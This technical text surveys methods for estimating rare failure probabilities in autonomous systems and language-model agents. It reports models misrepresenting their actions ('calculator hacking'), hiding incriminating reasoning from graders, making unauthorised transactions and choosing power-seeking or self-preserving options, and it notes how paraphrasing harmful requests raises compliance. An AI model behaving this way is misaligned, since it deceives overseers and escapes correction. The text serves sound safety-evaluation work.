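Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the proposal depend on the state of the simulation. Their neural network takes the current state and returns the centre and spread of the distribution for the next disturbance. For example, an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller tries to keep upright, can fall to the left or to the right. A proposal that ignores the state must be set to push in one direction, but a state-dependent proposal can push the pole further in whichever direction it is already leaning, so a single rule covers both failure modes.

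Ideally, the network would learn from examples drawn from the failure distribution, but none are available. Training starts instead with a softened version of that distribution, in which near misses still have a small probability. Each new run from the current proposal can replace one in an existing collection, and a higher weight under the softened distribution makes this more likely. The network then learns to make the disturbances in the collection more probable, and the cycle repeats.

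They tested the method, called SPAIS, on four systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The table gives the average size of the relative error.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
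| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The problem in the two-sided example also occurred in the pendulum experiment, where the cross-entropy method pushed the pole in only one direction. Its estimates were on average 54% too low but varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the experiment would have made the wrong answer look more certain. In the collision avoidance test, the method similarly favoured intruding aircraft that approached from below, while SPAIS found failures from above and below about equally.

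The F-16's safety system has to level the wings before pulling up. SPAIS learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the pull-up. A proposal that applied the same disturbance at every step could hardly have produced this timing.

The "true" values were estimated from 10 million Monte Carlo runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced only about 196 failures, so the "true" value itself has an error of about 7%. SPAIS's error of 6% is therefore about as small as this experiment could measure.

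SPAIS assumes that disturbances are continuous and that the engineer can calculate their probability density in each state. It also requires access to the state, which would be difficult with the ACAS X prototypes because part of their state is hidden. The weights would still be correct if the proposal used only the aircraft's positions and speeds, but SPAIS might miss failures that depend on the hidden part.

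### When each run is expensive

Tens of thousands of runs may be too many if each one takes minutes. Engineers can then fit a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts the result of a run from its inputs. A common choice is a *Gaussian process*, which bases each prediction on runs with similar inputs and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* uses this approach for systems that report only whether they failed, not how close they came to failing. In each round, the method chooses three new runs: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between failure and safety, and one drawn at random from the predicted failures. At least at first, all three choices take account of how likely the inputs are in operation.

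The main test case was a neural network that detects runways in camera images during landing. The researchers used a flight simulator to produce the images, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. In 999 runs, the method found 571 cases in which the network missed the runway, and it estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. The same number of Monte Carlo runs would have produced about six failures, and estimating the probability with an error of 10% would have required about 17,000 Monte Carlo runs. The company behind the detector was using the method to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

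A smaller experiment, limited to 90 runs, shows why the method needs all three choices. The test problem had two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other.

| How the method chose runs | Share of runs that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Near the predicted boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| From the predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| Where uncertainty was highest only | 4% | 4.4% |
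| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

A method that finds many failures does not necessarily estimate their probability accurately. The method that found the most had an error of 22% in its estimate, while pure exploration found very few and was nearly as accurate as the full method.

For systems that always give the same result for the same inputs, the final estimate comes from evaluating the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points, so it is only as accurate as the surrogate. A grid this fine is also impractical with many inputs, because ten inputs would need about 10²⁷ points.

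Renganathan and Booth address the surrogate's errors by adding a correction based on real runs:

$$\hat{P} = \hat{P}_{\text{surrogate}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{fails}_i - \text{predicted to fail}_i\right] w(x_i)$$

The bracket is 1 if the surrogate missed a failure, −1 if it predicted a failure that did not happen, and 0 if it was right. The same real runs also help choose the proposal, which saves money compared with methods that need one set of runs to fit the surrogate and another to estimate the probability. However, the correction is limited because a Gaussian process fitted to exact results reproduces them exactly, so only runs made after the latest fit can reveal an error.

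Their proposal always draws a share of its runs from the disturbance model, in case the surrogate is missing something. In one test with four failure regions, the method had found one region after five runs and all four after 45. In another, a rotating shaft could fail by yielding or by twisting too far. The method accurately estimated its failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ in fewer than 100 runs, whereas Monte Carlo testing would need about 21 million runs for an error of 10%.

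These savings are large, but none of the tests had more than five inputs. Renganathan and Booth say that both the surrogate and the method for fitting the proposal scale poorly to more inputs, and that abrupt changes in the system's behaviour could slow the method down. They prove that the proposal eventually converges to the failure distribution, but not how many runs this takes. Random exploration alone would need about a million draws to find an isolated region with a probability of one in a million, so a test of 100 runs has to rely on the surrogate to find it.

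### Generating failures with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, and is best known for generating images. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, trained one to generate a system's inputs together with the behaviour that follows. They then steered it towards failures by sampling in proportion to

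$$p_\theta(z)\,e^{\beta S(z)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the distribution the model has learned, $z$ is an input with its resulting behaviour, $S$ is a score that should be higher for failures, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high scores. They proved that this makes failures more common if failing runs tend to score higher than safe ones.

The results depended heavily on that condition. In one test, a line of five cars had to keep more than a minimum distance apart. The new method found a violation in 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with 110.5 for a leading alternative called FReaK. On an automatic transmission, FReaK did better throughout, and the new method never found a violation of three of the ten requirements. Two of those three concerned gear changes, where many different inputs receive the same score, so the score cannot guide the search.

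The counts for the diffusion method leave out the 4,000 examples used to train it. Engineers can reuse the trained model for other requirements on the same system, but for a single requirement the alternative may well take less computation in total.

Khandait and colleagues describe their method as importance sampling, but it searches for failures and does not estimate their probability. Estimating it would require weights relative to the disturbance model, and the method uses only the distribution its network has learned. They also warn that a larger $\beta$ can magnify the network's errors.

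*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* describes the first use of diffusion-based failure sampling, which generates a range of failures, on a commercial driverless truck system. The method found rare failures, as did adaptive stress testing. Earlier demonstrations of such methods used much simpler driving software.

### Guarantees after a finite number of runs

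Most of the guarantees above hold only in the limit of endless testing. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper bound on the failure probability that holds after a fixed number of runs. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from a proposal that favours failures and the rest from the disturbance model. This is called a *defensive mixture*, and it ensures that no weight can exceed

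$$w_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

In the two-sided example, this would prevent the weight of 2 × 10¹⁶. With the weights limited, the failure probability is below the following bound with confidence $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is now the chance that the bound is wrong:

$$P \;\leq\; \hat{P} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\,w_{\max}$$

$\hat{P}$ is the importance sampling estimate and $\hat{V}$ is the measured variance of the weighted results. A good proposal reduces the variance and so tightens the bound.

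One test used a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. About 1.37% of flights failed. After a million runs, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for a standard bound based on counting failures in Monte Carlo runs, both at 99.9999% confidence. The improvement was modest, and these failures were not very rare.

The last term of the bound limits its use for very rare failures. Even if no run fails, the bound at 95% confidence cannot fall below about $8.6\,w_{\max}/n$. Showing that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁹ would therefore take more than 8.6 billion runs, while the rule of three requires only 3 billion runs without a failure.

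A better formula could reduce the 8.6, but not below the 3 in the rule of three. Any proposal that makes some disturbances more common must make others less common, and in a black box the failures could be among those made less common. Importance sampling can therefore improve on the rule of three only if the engineer knows something about where failures occur, for example that the score improves on the way to every failure, or that similar inputs give similar results. As with the independence of software versions, checking such an assumption could take as many runs as it saves.

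## Rare failures of language-model agents

The collision avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested always gives the same advisory for the same inputs, so all the randomness in their encounters came from outside the software. A language model's output usually varies even when its input is the same. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the computer draws one at random. An *agent* is a language model that can also act, for instance by running commands or editing files. Given the same instruction, an agent can therefore tidy a folder in one run and delete a database in another.

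An engineer can treat these draws as disturbances and keep the definitions used so far. The problem becomes easier in one respect, because the language model computes the exact probabilities of the draws and nobody has to fit a disturbance model to them. But the prompts that people will send also vary, and no exact model of those exists.

### Two failure probabilities

Write $c$ for a prompt, including any instructions and earlier conversation. There are then two failure probabilities to estimate:

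$$\mu(c) = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid c), \qquad P = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\mu(c)\right]$$

A model's failure rate on a single prompt is the share of its possible outputs that end in failure. Its failure rate in use is the average of this share over the prompts it receives.

Two imaginary models, A and B, have the same $P$ but are dangerous in different ways. Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it receives a prompt, whatever the prompt. Model B always fails on one prompt in a million and never fails on the rest. Someone who sends model A the same prompt a million times has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. Repeating an ordinary prompt never makes model B fail, but anyone who finds a bad prompt can make it fail at will.

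*Red teaming* means trying to find prompts that make a model fail. It is a form of falsification, so it can find model B's bad prompt without showing that only one prompt in a million causes such a failure.

Safety tests often draw only one or a few outputs per prompt, which gives little information about $\mu(c)$. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models without trying to bypass their safeguards. They first generated one answer per request by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random.

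| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second.

### Why the usual tools strain

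GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that this allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. The number of possible sequences does not by itself make Monte Carlo testing harder, but it causes problems for methods meant to need fewer runs.

Dynamic programming saved work in the driving example because many trajectories pass through the same state. A language model's next token depends on all the text before it, so the state is the whole text so far, and only one path leads to each state. A table of states would need an entry for every possible text, and the entry for the empty text would be $\mu(c)$, the number the engineer wants to find.

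Multilevel splitting and guided search need a score for how close a run came to failure, even if it did not fail. For two aircraft, this score can be the distance between them, which can be measured at every moment. A language model's refusal gives no sign of how close the model came to complying. Similarly, an agent about to delete the wrong folder may look just like one about to delete the right folder until it issues the command.

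Importance sampling avoids the need for such a score if a good proposal is available, but small errors in the proposal multiply over the tokens of an output, as they do over the steps of a long simulation. Suppose the proposal gives every token of one harmful answer 10% less probability than the original model does. The answer's weight is 194 after 50 tokens and 1.4 billion after 200. One such answer could outweigh all the others in the estimate, and most samples would not contain it.

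### When the prompts are random

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with a case simple enough to check. They removed the randomness in the output by always taking the most probable token, and counted a "failure" when this was a particular token chosen in advance. The prompts were strings of random tokens of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of computer code. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts through each of three tiny models to get reference probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 uses of the model. The reference runs contained only about four cases of each of the rarest tokens.

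Importance sampling gave the best estimates. One version adjusted the probabilities at each position in the prompt separately and did better on the smaller models. Another, which did better on the larger models, changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler, as long as someone can calculate how likely it was to produce each prompt.

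Their other approach, which did not search for failures, split the model's final internal signals into two uncorrelated parts and recombined them across prompts, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This works only if the parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be extreme together, so Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence between software versions applies here too. The estimates were better than with plain sampling but worse than with importance sampling.

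Wu and Hilton still think such methods are worth developing, and give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. Finding an input that produces one particular number is practically impossible, but the probability of that number is easy to work out by treating the function as random. A method that has to find a failure before it can estimate anything would not work here.

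Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed a question closer to a release decision, which is how many failures to expect from a hundred thousand queries when a thousand test queries have produced none. They estimate $\mu(c)$ for every test query, including those that have never caused a failure. Like miss distance in encounters between aircraft, this estimate distinguishes queries that nearly cause a failure from those that are nowhere near causing one.

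Let $Q(n)$ be the level that $\mu(c)$ exceeds for one query in $n$. To forecast it, they convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln \mu)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls roughly in a straight line:

$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

Setting the share to $1/n$ and converting the score back to a probability gives

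$$-\ln Q(n) \approx e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as a power of $n$, and the worst query's probability rises towards 1. In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in queries halves $-\ln Q$. The first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| One query in | $-\ln Q$ | Chance that the query causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
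| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

One answer to each of the thousand test queries would almost certainly show nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, produced forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases, so typical queries are a poor guide to the worst ones.

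In most of these tests, "failure" meant one particular harmful answer, whose probability the model can compute in a single pass. Sampling many answers and checking each for a keyword that indicates failure is more realistic but takes much more computation. In a smaller test that used sampling, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

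Jones and colleagues also varied the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job, such as sales or medicine, and forecast how often the assistant would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, the assistant was choosing between two written options, and they caution that it might act differently when no options are listed.

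The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of query after release as in the test, and that the worst queries follow the same pattern as the less bad ones. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains some odd feature that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no such query, in which case the line fitted to the test results would not account for these failures.

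### When the outputs are random

Angell and colleagues estimate $\mu(c)$ for one prompt at a time by importance sampling. The proposal is an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, but the estimate still describes the original model. To limit the variation in the importance weights, the altered copy can write only the opening of an answer and leave the rest to the original, so that only the tokens in the opening affect the weight. A version of the cross-entropy method chooses the length of the opening and the strength of the alteration.

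The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than Monte Carlo testing. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. The comparisons used a count of failures in 10,000 ordinary answers as the reference, which would contain about one failure at that rate. The agreement is therefore convincing for more common failures but imprecise for the rarest. Some published estimates go as low as five in a trillion, which a count of that size could not check.

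Angell and colleagues could estimate $\mu(c)$ with little compute, so they also tested how much the wording of a request matters. They had another language model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. One request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but the chance was 28% for its most effective paraphrase. If users chose equally among the 26 wordings, the average would be at least 1%, more than 80,000 times the figure for the original. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produce harmful answers quickly.

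A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be nearly useless as an estimate of $P$. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding estimates for many prompts into forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. In their trial, estimates from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But both groups came from the same collection, so the trial did not test new kinds of request.

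Their method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to build and tune the proposal, but there may be no examples of a failure that happens once in a billion outputs. Yang and colleagues instead train the altered copy to raise a guiding signal that tends to accompany the failure, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original model. The penalty grows stronger when the weights become too uneven.

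To check such an estimate, they used rare events whose true probabilities they could measure, such as a given token appearing somewhere in the next 50 tokens. In each ordinary run, they added up the probabilities the model gave this token at each step until it first appeared, then averaged these sums over many runs. The expected value of the sum is exactly the probability that the token appears, and even runs in which it never appears contribute to the average. This gave accurate reference values for probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

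The table shows how many runs of GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) it took for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The count in the last column includes training the altered copy. The first row is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary runs | Runs of the altered copy | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token appears within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
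| Three tokens appear in order within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens appear in any order within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three very common tokens appear in order within 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times the cost) |

The third column uses the rule of three because the estimate from ordinary runs stays at zero until the event occurs.

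For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average reduction in runs compared with Monte Carlo testing stayed above 800-fold at every reported level of accuracy for GPT-2 Small. Testing Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters, also took far fewer runs, about 1,400 instead of 135 million for outputs of ten tokens, though its errors were generally larger. The reductions for three tokens are much smaller, partly because those events are less rare. They are also harder to sample, since the proposal distribution has to cover many ways of fitting the tokens into a sentence.

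None of these events is harmful, and the guiding signal was about as good as it could be because it was the probability of the token itself. For an agent that might delete important data, Yang and colleagues suggest a signal such as the probability of a delete command. This signal wastes some runs if it also favours harmless deletions. If it ignores another route to the same damage, such as overwriting the files, the estimate may miss that failure mode, as in the two-sided example, and be far too low even though the observed weights look steady.

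### Errors in the grader

A simulator can measure whether two aircraft came within 500 feet, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement. With thousands of answers to check, researchers usually give this task to another language model, the *grader*. Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. A million outputs then produce about 1,000 false flags and one correct one. Someone who counted every flag as a failure would estimate the failure probability about 1,000 times too high.

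Let $s$ be the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The rate of flags is

$$P_{\text{flag}} = sP + f(1-P) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{P_{\text{flag}} - f}{s - f}$$

The correction on the right works well for common failures, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the engineer's value for $f$ is off by 1%, the error is ten times the harm rate. Measuring $f$ to within one in a million would require checking about a billion harmless outputs by hand.

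It is far easier to have people read only the flagged outputs, about 1,000 per million. This removes most false alarms, but if the grader fails to flag half of the harmful outputs, the estimate will still be half the true rate, and the missed cases will be scattered among the 999,000 outputs that nobody has read.

With enough samples, importance sampling converges on the rate of flags rather than the rate of harm, so it does not correct for false alarms. With few samples, the estimate is less predictable because the proposal distribution seldom produces ordinary answers. The sample may therefore miss the false alarms altogether or include one with a very large weight.

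The repeated-sampling results give a rough check on the grader that Angell and colleagues used. If it had wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000 as harmful, nearly every request to every model would have had at least one flagged answer among its 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests did. If the false-alarm rate is about the same for all requests, it is at most 2 in 100,000 for that model's answers. A grader with that rate is adequate for studying failures that occur once in 1,000 answers, but not those that occur once in a million.

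### Replaying real traffic

None of the methods above supplies the distribution of prompts, but a developer with a model already in service can take it from users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details, deletes the last answer and has the new model write another. A grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same grader examines real traffic to check the forecast.

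OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4, a factor of about 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the replay did not reproduce the production system closely enough. With a perfect reproduction, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

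On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues emphasise that replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours replay, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be. More usefully, replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases with large changes, whereas assuming no change cannot predict a direction.

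The same grader produced both the forecast and the later figure, so many of its mistakes cancel out when the two are compared. A forecast can therefore accurately predict the grader's flags even if it is a poor estimate of actual harm.

Replay is also a form of Monte Carlo testing, so it cannot reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. OpenAI calculates that replaying 100,000 of these gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 0.003%, which matches the rule of three (3/100,000).

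### Agents on long tasks

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A second model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. When the simulator had these resources, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when it did not.

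OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information there, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour they miss. This probably does not explain the whole drop, because Astra also took fewer harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in OpenAI's tests of browsing and office work.

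If a serious failure never occurred in 54,000 replayed tasks, the rule of three would support a rate below 1 in 18,000, provided the grader missed nothing and future tasks resembled past ones. At a rate of 1 in 18,000, a service that ran a million tasks a day would have about 55 such failures daily.

Importance sampling could in principle estimate lower rates. Angell and colleagues sketch how to extend their method to conversations with many turns. The responses of users and tools follow the same distribution whether they are replying to the original model or the altered copy, so they cancel out of the weight, which depends only on the model's own tokens. But a long task can involve many such tokens, and if the altered copy gives each one 0.1% less probability than the original does, the weight reaches about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens. Their experiments covered single answers from models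 that do not reason at length before replying, and those of Yang and colleagues covered at most 50 tokens, so neither shows that the weights would stay manageable over a whole agent task.

Both methods also need access to the model's internal parameters, which the developers of the most capable models rarely share, so outside testers mostly have to count failures in ordinary runs. A developer could combine the approaches by replaying risky conversations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest, and then using an altered copy of the model to estimate $\mu(c)$ for each conversation. Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast after release as real queries arrive, so that it could give warning before the first failure.

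## Tracing failures to their causes

To decide what to repair, engineers need to understand how a system's failures come about, not just how often it fails. Unlike accident investigators, engineers who have found a failure in a simulator can run it again with one thing changed.

### One encounter, several causes

Causal terms need fixed meanings before anyone can test a causal claim:

- A *contributing factor* is a condition whose removal, with everything else as it was, would have prevented the failure or made it much less likely.
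- The *trigger* is the event that starts the final sequence, after which the failure follows unless something intervenes.
- The *cause* is the whole combination of contributing factors, including how they acted on one another.
- A *failure mode* is a group of failures with the same kind of cause.

In the ACAS X encounter described earlier, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between an advisory to climb and the pilot's response. The crossing was the trigger, because climbing then brought the aircraft together instead of separating them. The contributing factors included the response delay, the turns towards each other and the pilot's two earlier vertical manoeuvres. The cause was that the advisory suited the aircraft's relative altitudes when it was issued but took effect after they had reversed, with too little time left to correct it.

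Lee and colleagues identified these factors by examining the encounter. Rerunning it would test them, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Aircraft A is 60 feet above aircraft B and descending at 20 feet per second, while B flies level, when the system advises A to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A's pilot responds after five seconds, when A is already 40 feet below B, and accelerates upwards at a quarter of $g$. The aircraft pass each other 12 seconds after the advisory.

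| Change to the encounter | Vertical separation as the aircraft pass (feet) | NMAC? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Yes |
| The pilot responds after one second | 188 | No |
| The aircraft turn less sharply and pass after 20 seconds | 208 | No |
| A was flying level before the advisory | 196 | No |
| The system advises A to descend | 213 | No |

Any one of these changes prevents the NMAC, so each row identifies a contributing factor, and the reruns are no basis for calling one of them the real cause. The last row doesn't prove a software error, because A was above B when the system issued the advisory, and telling the higher aircraft to climb is usually right.

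Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes. If two faults are present and each would have produced the failure alone, the failure still occurs when only one is removed, so neither appears to be a cause.

A single rerun settles the matter only if nothing random happens after the change. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, the pilots' next manoeuvres depend on what the aircraft are doing, so the same random seeds produce different disturbances once the two versions part ways. The engineer then has to rerun each version many times and compare the failure rates:

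$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid h) - \Pr(\text{failure} \mid h')$$

Here $h$ is the history up to a chosen moment, and $h'$ is the same history with one factor changed. If about half the runs fail, the failure rates from 25 reruns of each version can differ by up to 28 percentage points by chance alone, so small experiments can detect only large effects.

### How ACAS X failed

Lee and colleagues sorted the NMACs they found by hand.

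| Failure mode | What happened |
|---|---|
| Badly timed crossing | The aircraft crossed in altitude, often while a pilot had yet to respond to the first advisory |
| High turn and vertical rates | One aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast |
| Manoeuvre against the advisory | A pilot flew the opposite way during the response delay, then complied |
| Sudden aggressive manoeuvre | A level aircraft abruptly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass |
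| Conflicting coordination | Each of three aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two |

Most of the NMACs involved several factors, and many would fit in more than one group. For example, the encounter in the second row also included a badly timed crossing, which the fast turn made worse by leaving the aircraft almost head-on at their closest point. Turns cause problems because the system has to estimate the other aircraft's motion from its distance, direction and altitude.

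The conflicting messages are the clearest case of a failure without a faulty part. Because aircraft coordinate in pairs, one of three may receive contradictory messages. It then stays level while the others pass above and below. This works as long as only one aircraft receives contradictory messages. In the near mid-air collisions that the search found, all three did, so all three stayed level. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem.

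Some three-aircraft encounters were difficult simply because an aircraft with traffic closing in from above and below has little room to manoeuvre. Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any advisory could have resolved the example they show.

The list also reflects how Lee and colleagues built the simulator. They left out traffic advisories, which warn pilots before the first instruction to manoeuvre, so sudden dives are probably even rarer in service than the simulation implied. The three-aircraft tests produced no NMACs from high turn rates, which they attribute to how they first positioned the aircraft. And because simulated pilots always complied after the delay, the simulation could not produce a case like Überlingen, where a crew kept flying against its advisory.

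Rerunning an encounter with different software but the same starting positions and seeds can show how the software contributed to a failure. In one such comparison, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. The encounter ended in an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS, which had advised both aircraft earlier. The later advisory therefore contributed to the NMAC. ACAS X alerts late by design, to spare crews many unnecessary advisories.

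### Grouping failures by readable rules

Sorting by hand is manageable for 18 NMACs but not for thousands. A *decision tree* can sort runs automatically by splitting them with a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question in an ordinary tree checks whether a single number exceeds a threshold, for example whether the maximum climb rate was above 2,000 feet per minute. These questions don't capture the order of events, which was what mattered in the crossing encounter.

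Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, replaced the thresholds with logical expressions built from a grammar, a set of rules that determines which expressions are allowed. If the grammar includes temporal logic, a question can describe a sequence. For example, a tree could ask whether the following was true of an encounter:

$$\Diamond\,(\text{advised}_1 \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{responding}_1 \;\wedge\; \text{crossing})$$

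The diamond means "at some moment", so the expression is true if, at some moment, pilot 1 had an advisory but had not begun to respond, and the aircraft were crossing in altitude. The answers leading to a group of NMACs also describe that group, and an engineer can check the description against the recorded encounters. The researchers applied the method to NMACs from simulations used in developing ACAS X, and to recordings of Australian Sign Language.

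A common measure of how well a question separates the runs is *Gini impurity*, the chance that two runs drawn at random from the same group had different outcomes. Suppose 10 of 100 encounters ended in an NMAC, so the impurity is 0.18. The crossing rule holds for 12 encounters, including eight of the NMACs, and splitting on it reduces the average impurity to 0.09. A threshold on turn rate that holds for 30 encounters, also including eight NMACs, reduces it only to 0.16, so the crossing rule would be the better first question for the tree.

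A grammar can generate so many expressions that some will fit the failures by chance. An irrelevant condition that holds in half of all encounters has a 1 in 256 chance of holding in all eight NMACs of a group, so about four in a thousand such conditions would do so. A rule that also fits new encounters is more believable, but it still describes only what the failures have in common. To learn whether the common feature contributed to the failures, the engineer has to change it and rerun the encounters.

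### A commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* groups failures by the shape of the disturbances that produced them. Researchers from Stanford and Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, tested commercial driving software in a simulated motorway scene. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and at every step of the simulation an error shifts where the truck perceives that vehicle to be.

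The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. At a distance $x$ ahead and $y$ to the side, their standard deviations are

$$\sigma_x = 0.02x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625y + 0.2$$

With distances in metres, a vehicle 50 metres ahead therefore has a typical error of two metres along the road. The researchers did not measure these errors on a real sensor. They treat the distribution as the worst that a safety specification would permit, and argue that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. Smaller errors may not always be safer, though, because a small error that persists in one direction for several seconds could put the truck at more risk than larger errors that cancel out.

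The study compared three ways of choosing the errors. Monte Carlo testing drew them at random, while adaptive stress testing trained an adversary for 1,000 runs to choose them. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* began with 500 random runs, trained a diffusion model on the 30% that came closest to a collision, and repeated the process with runs drawn from that model. After training, the two learned methods each had 300 test runs.

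| Method | Runs | Runs ending in collision | Average log-density of the errors | Average squared speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
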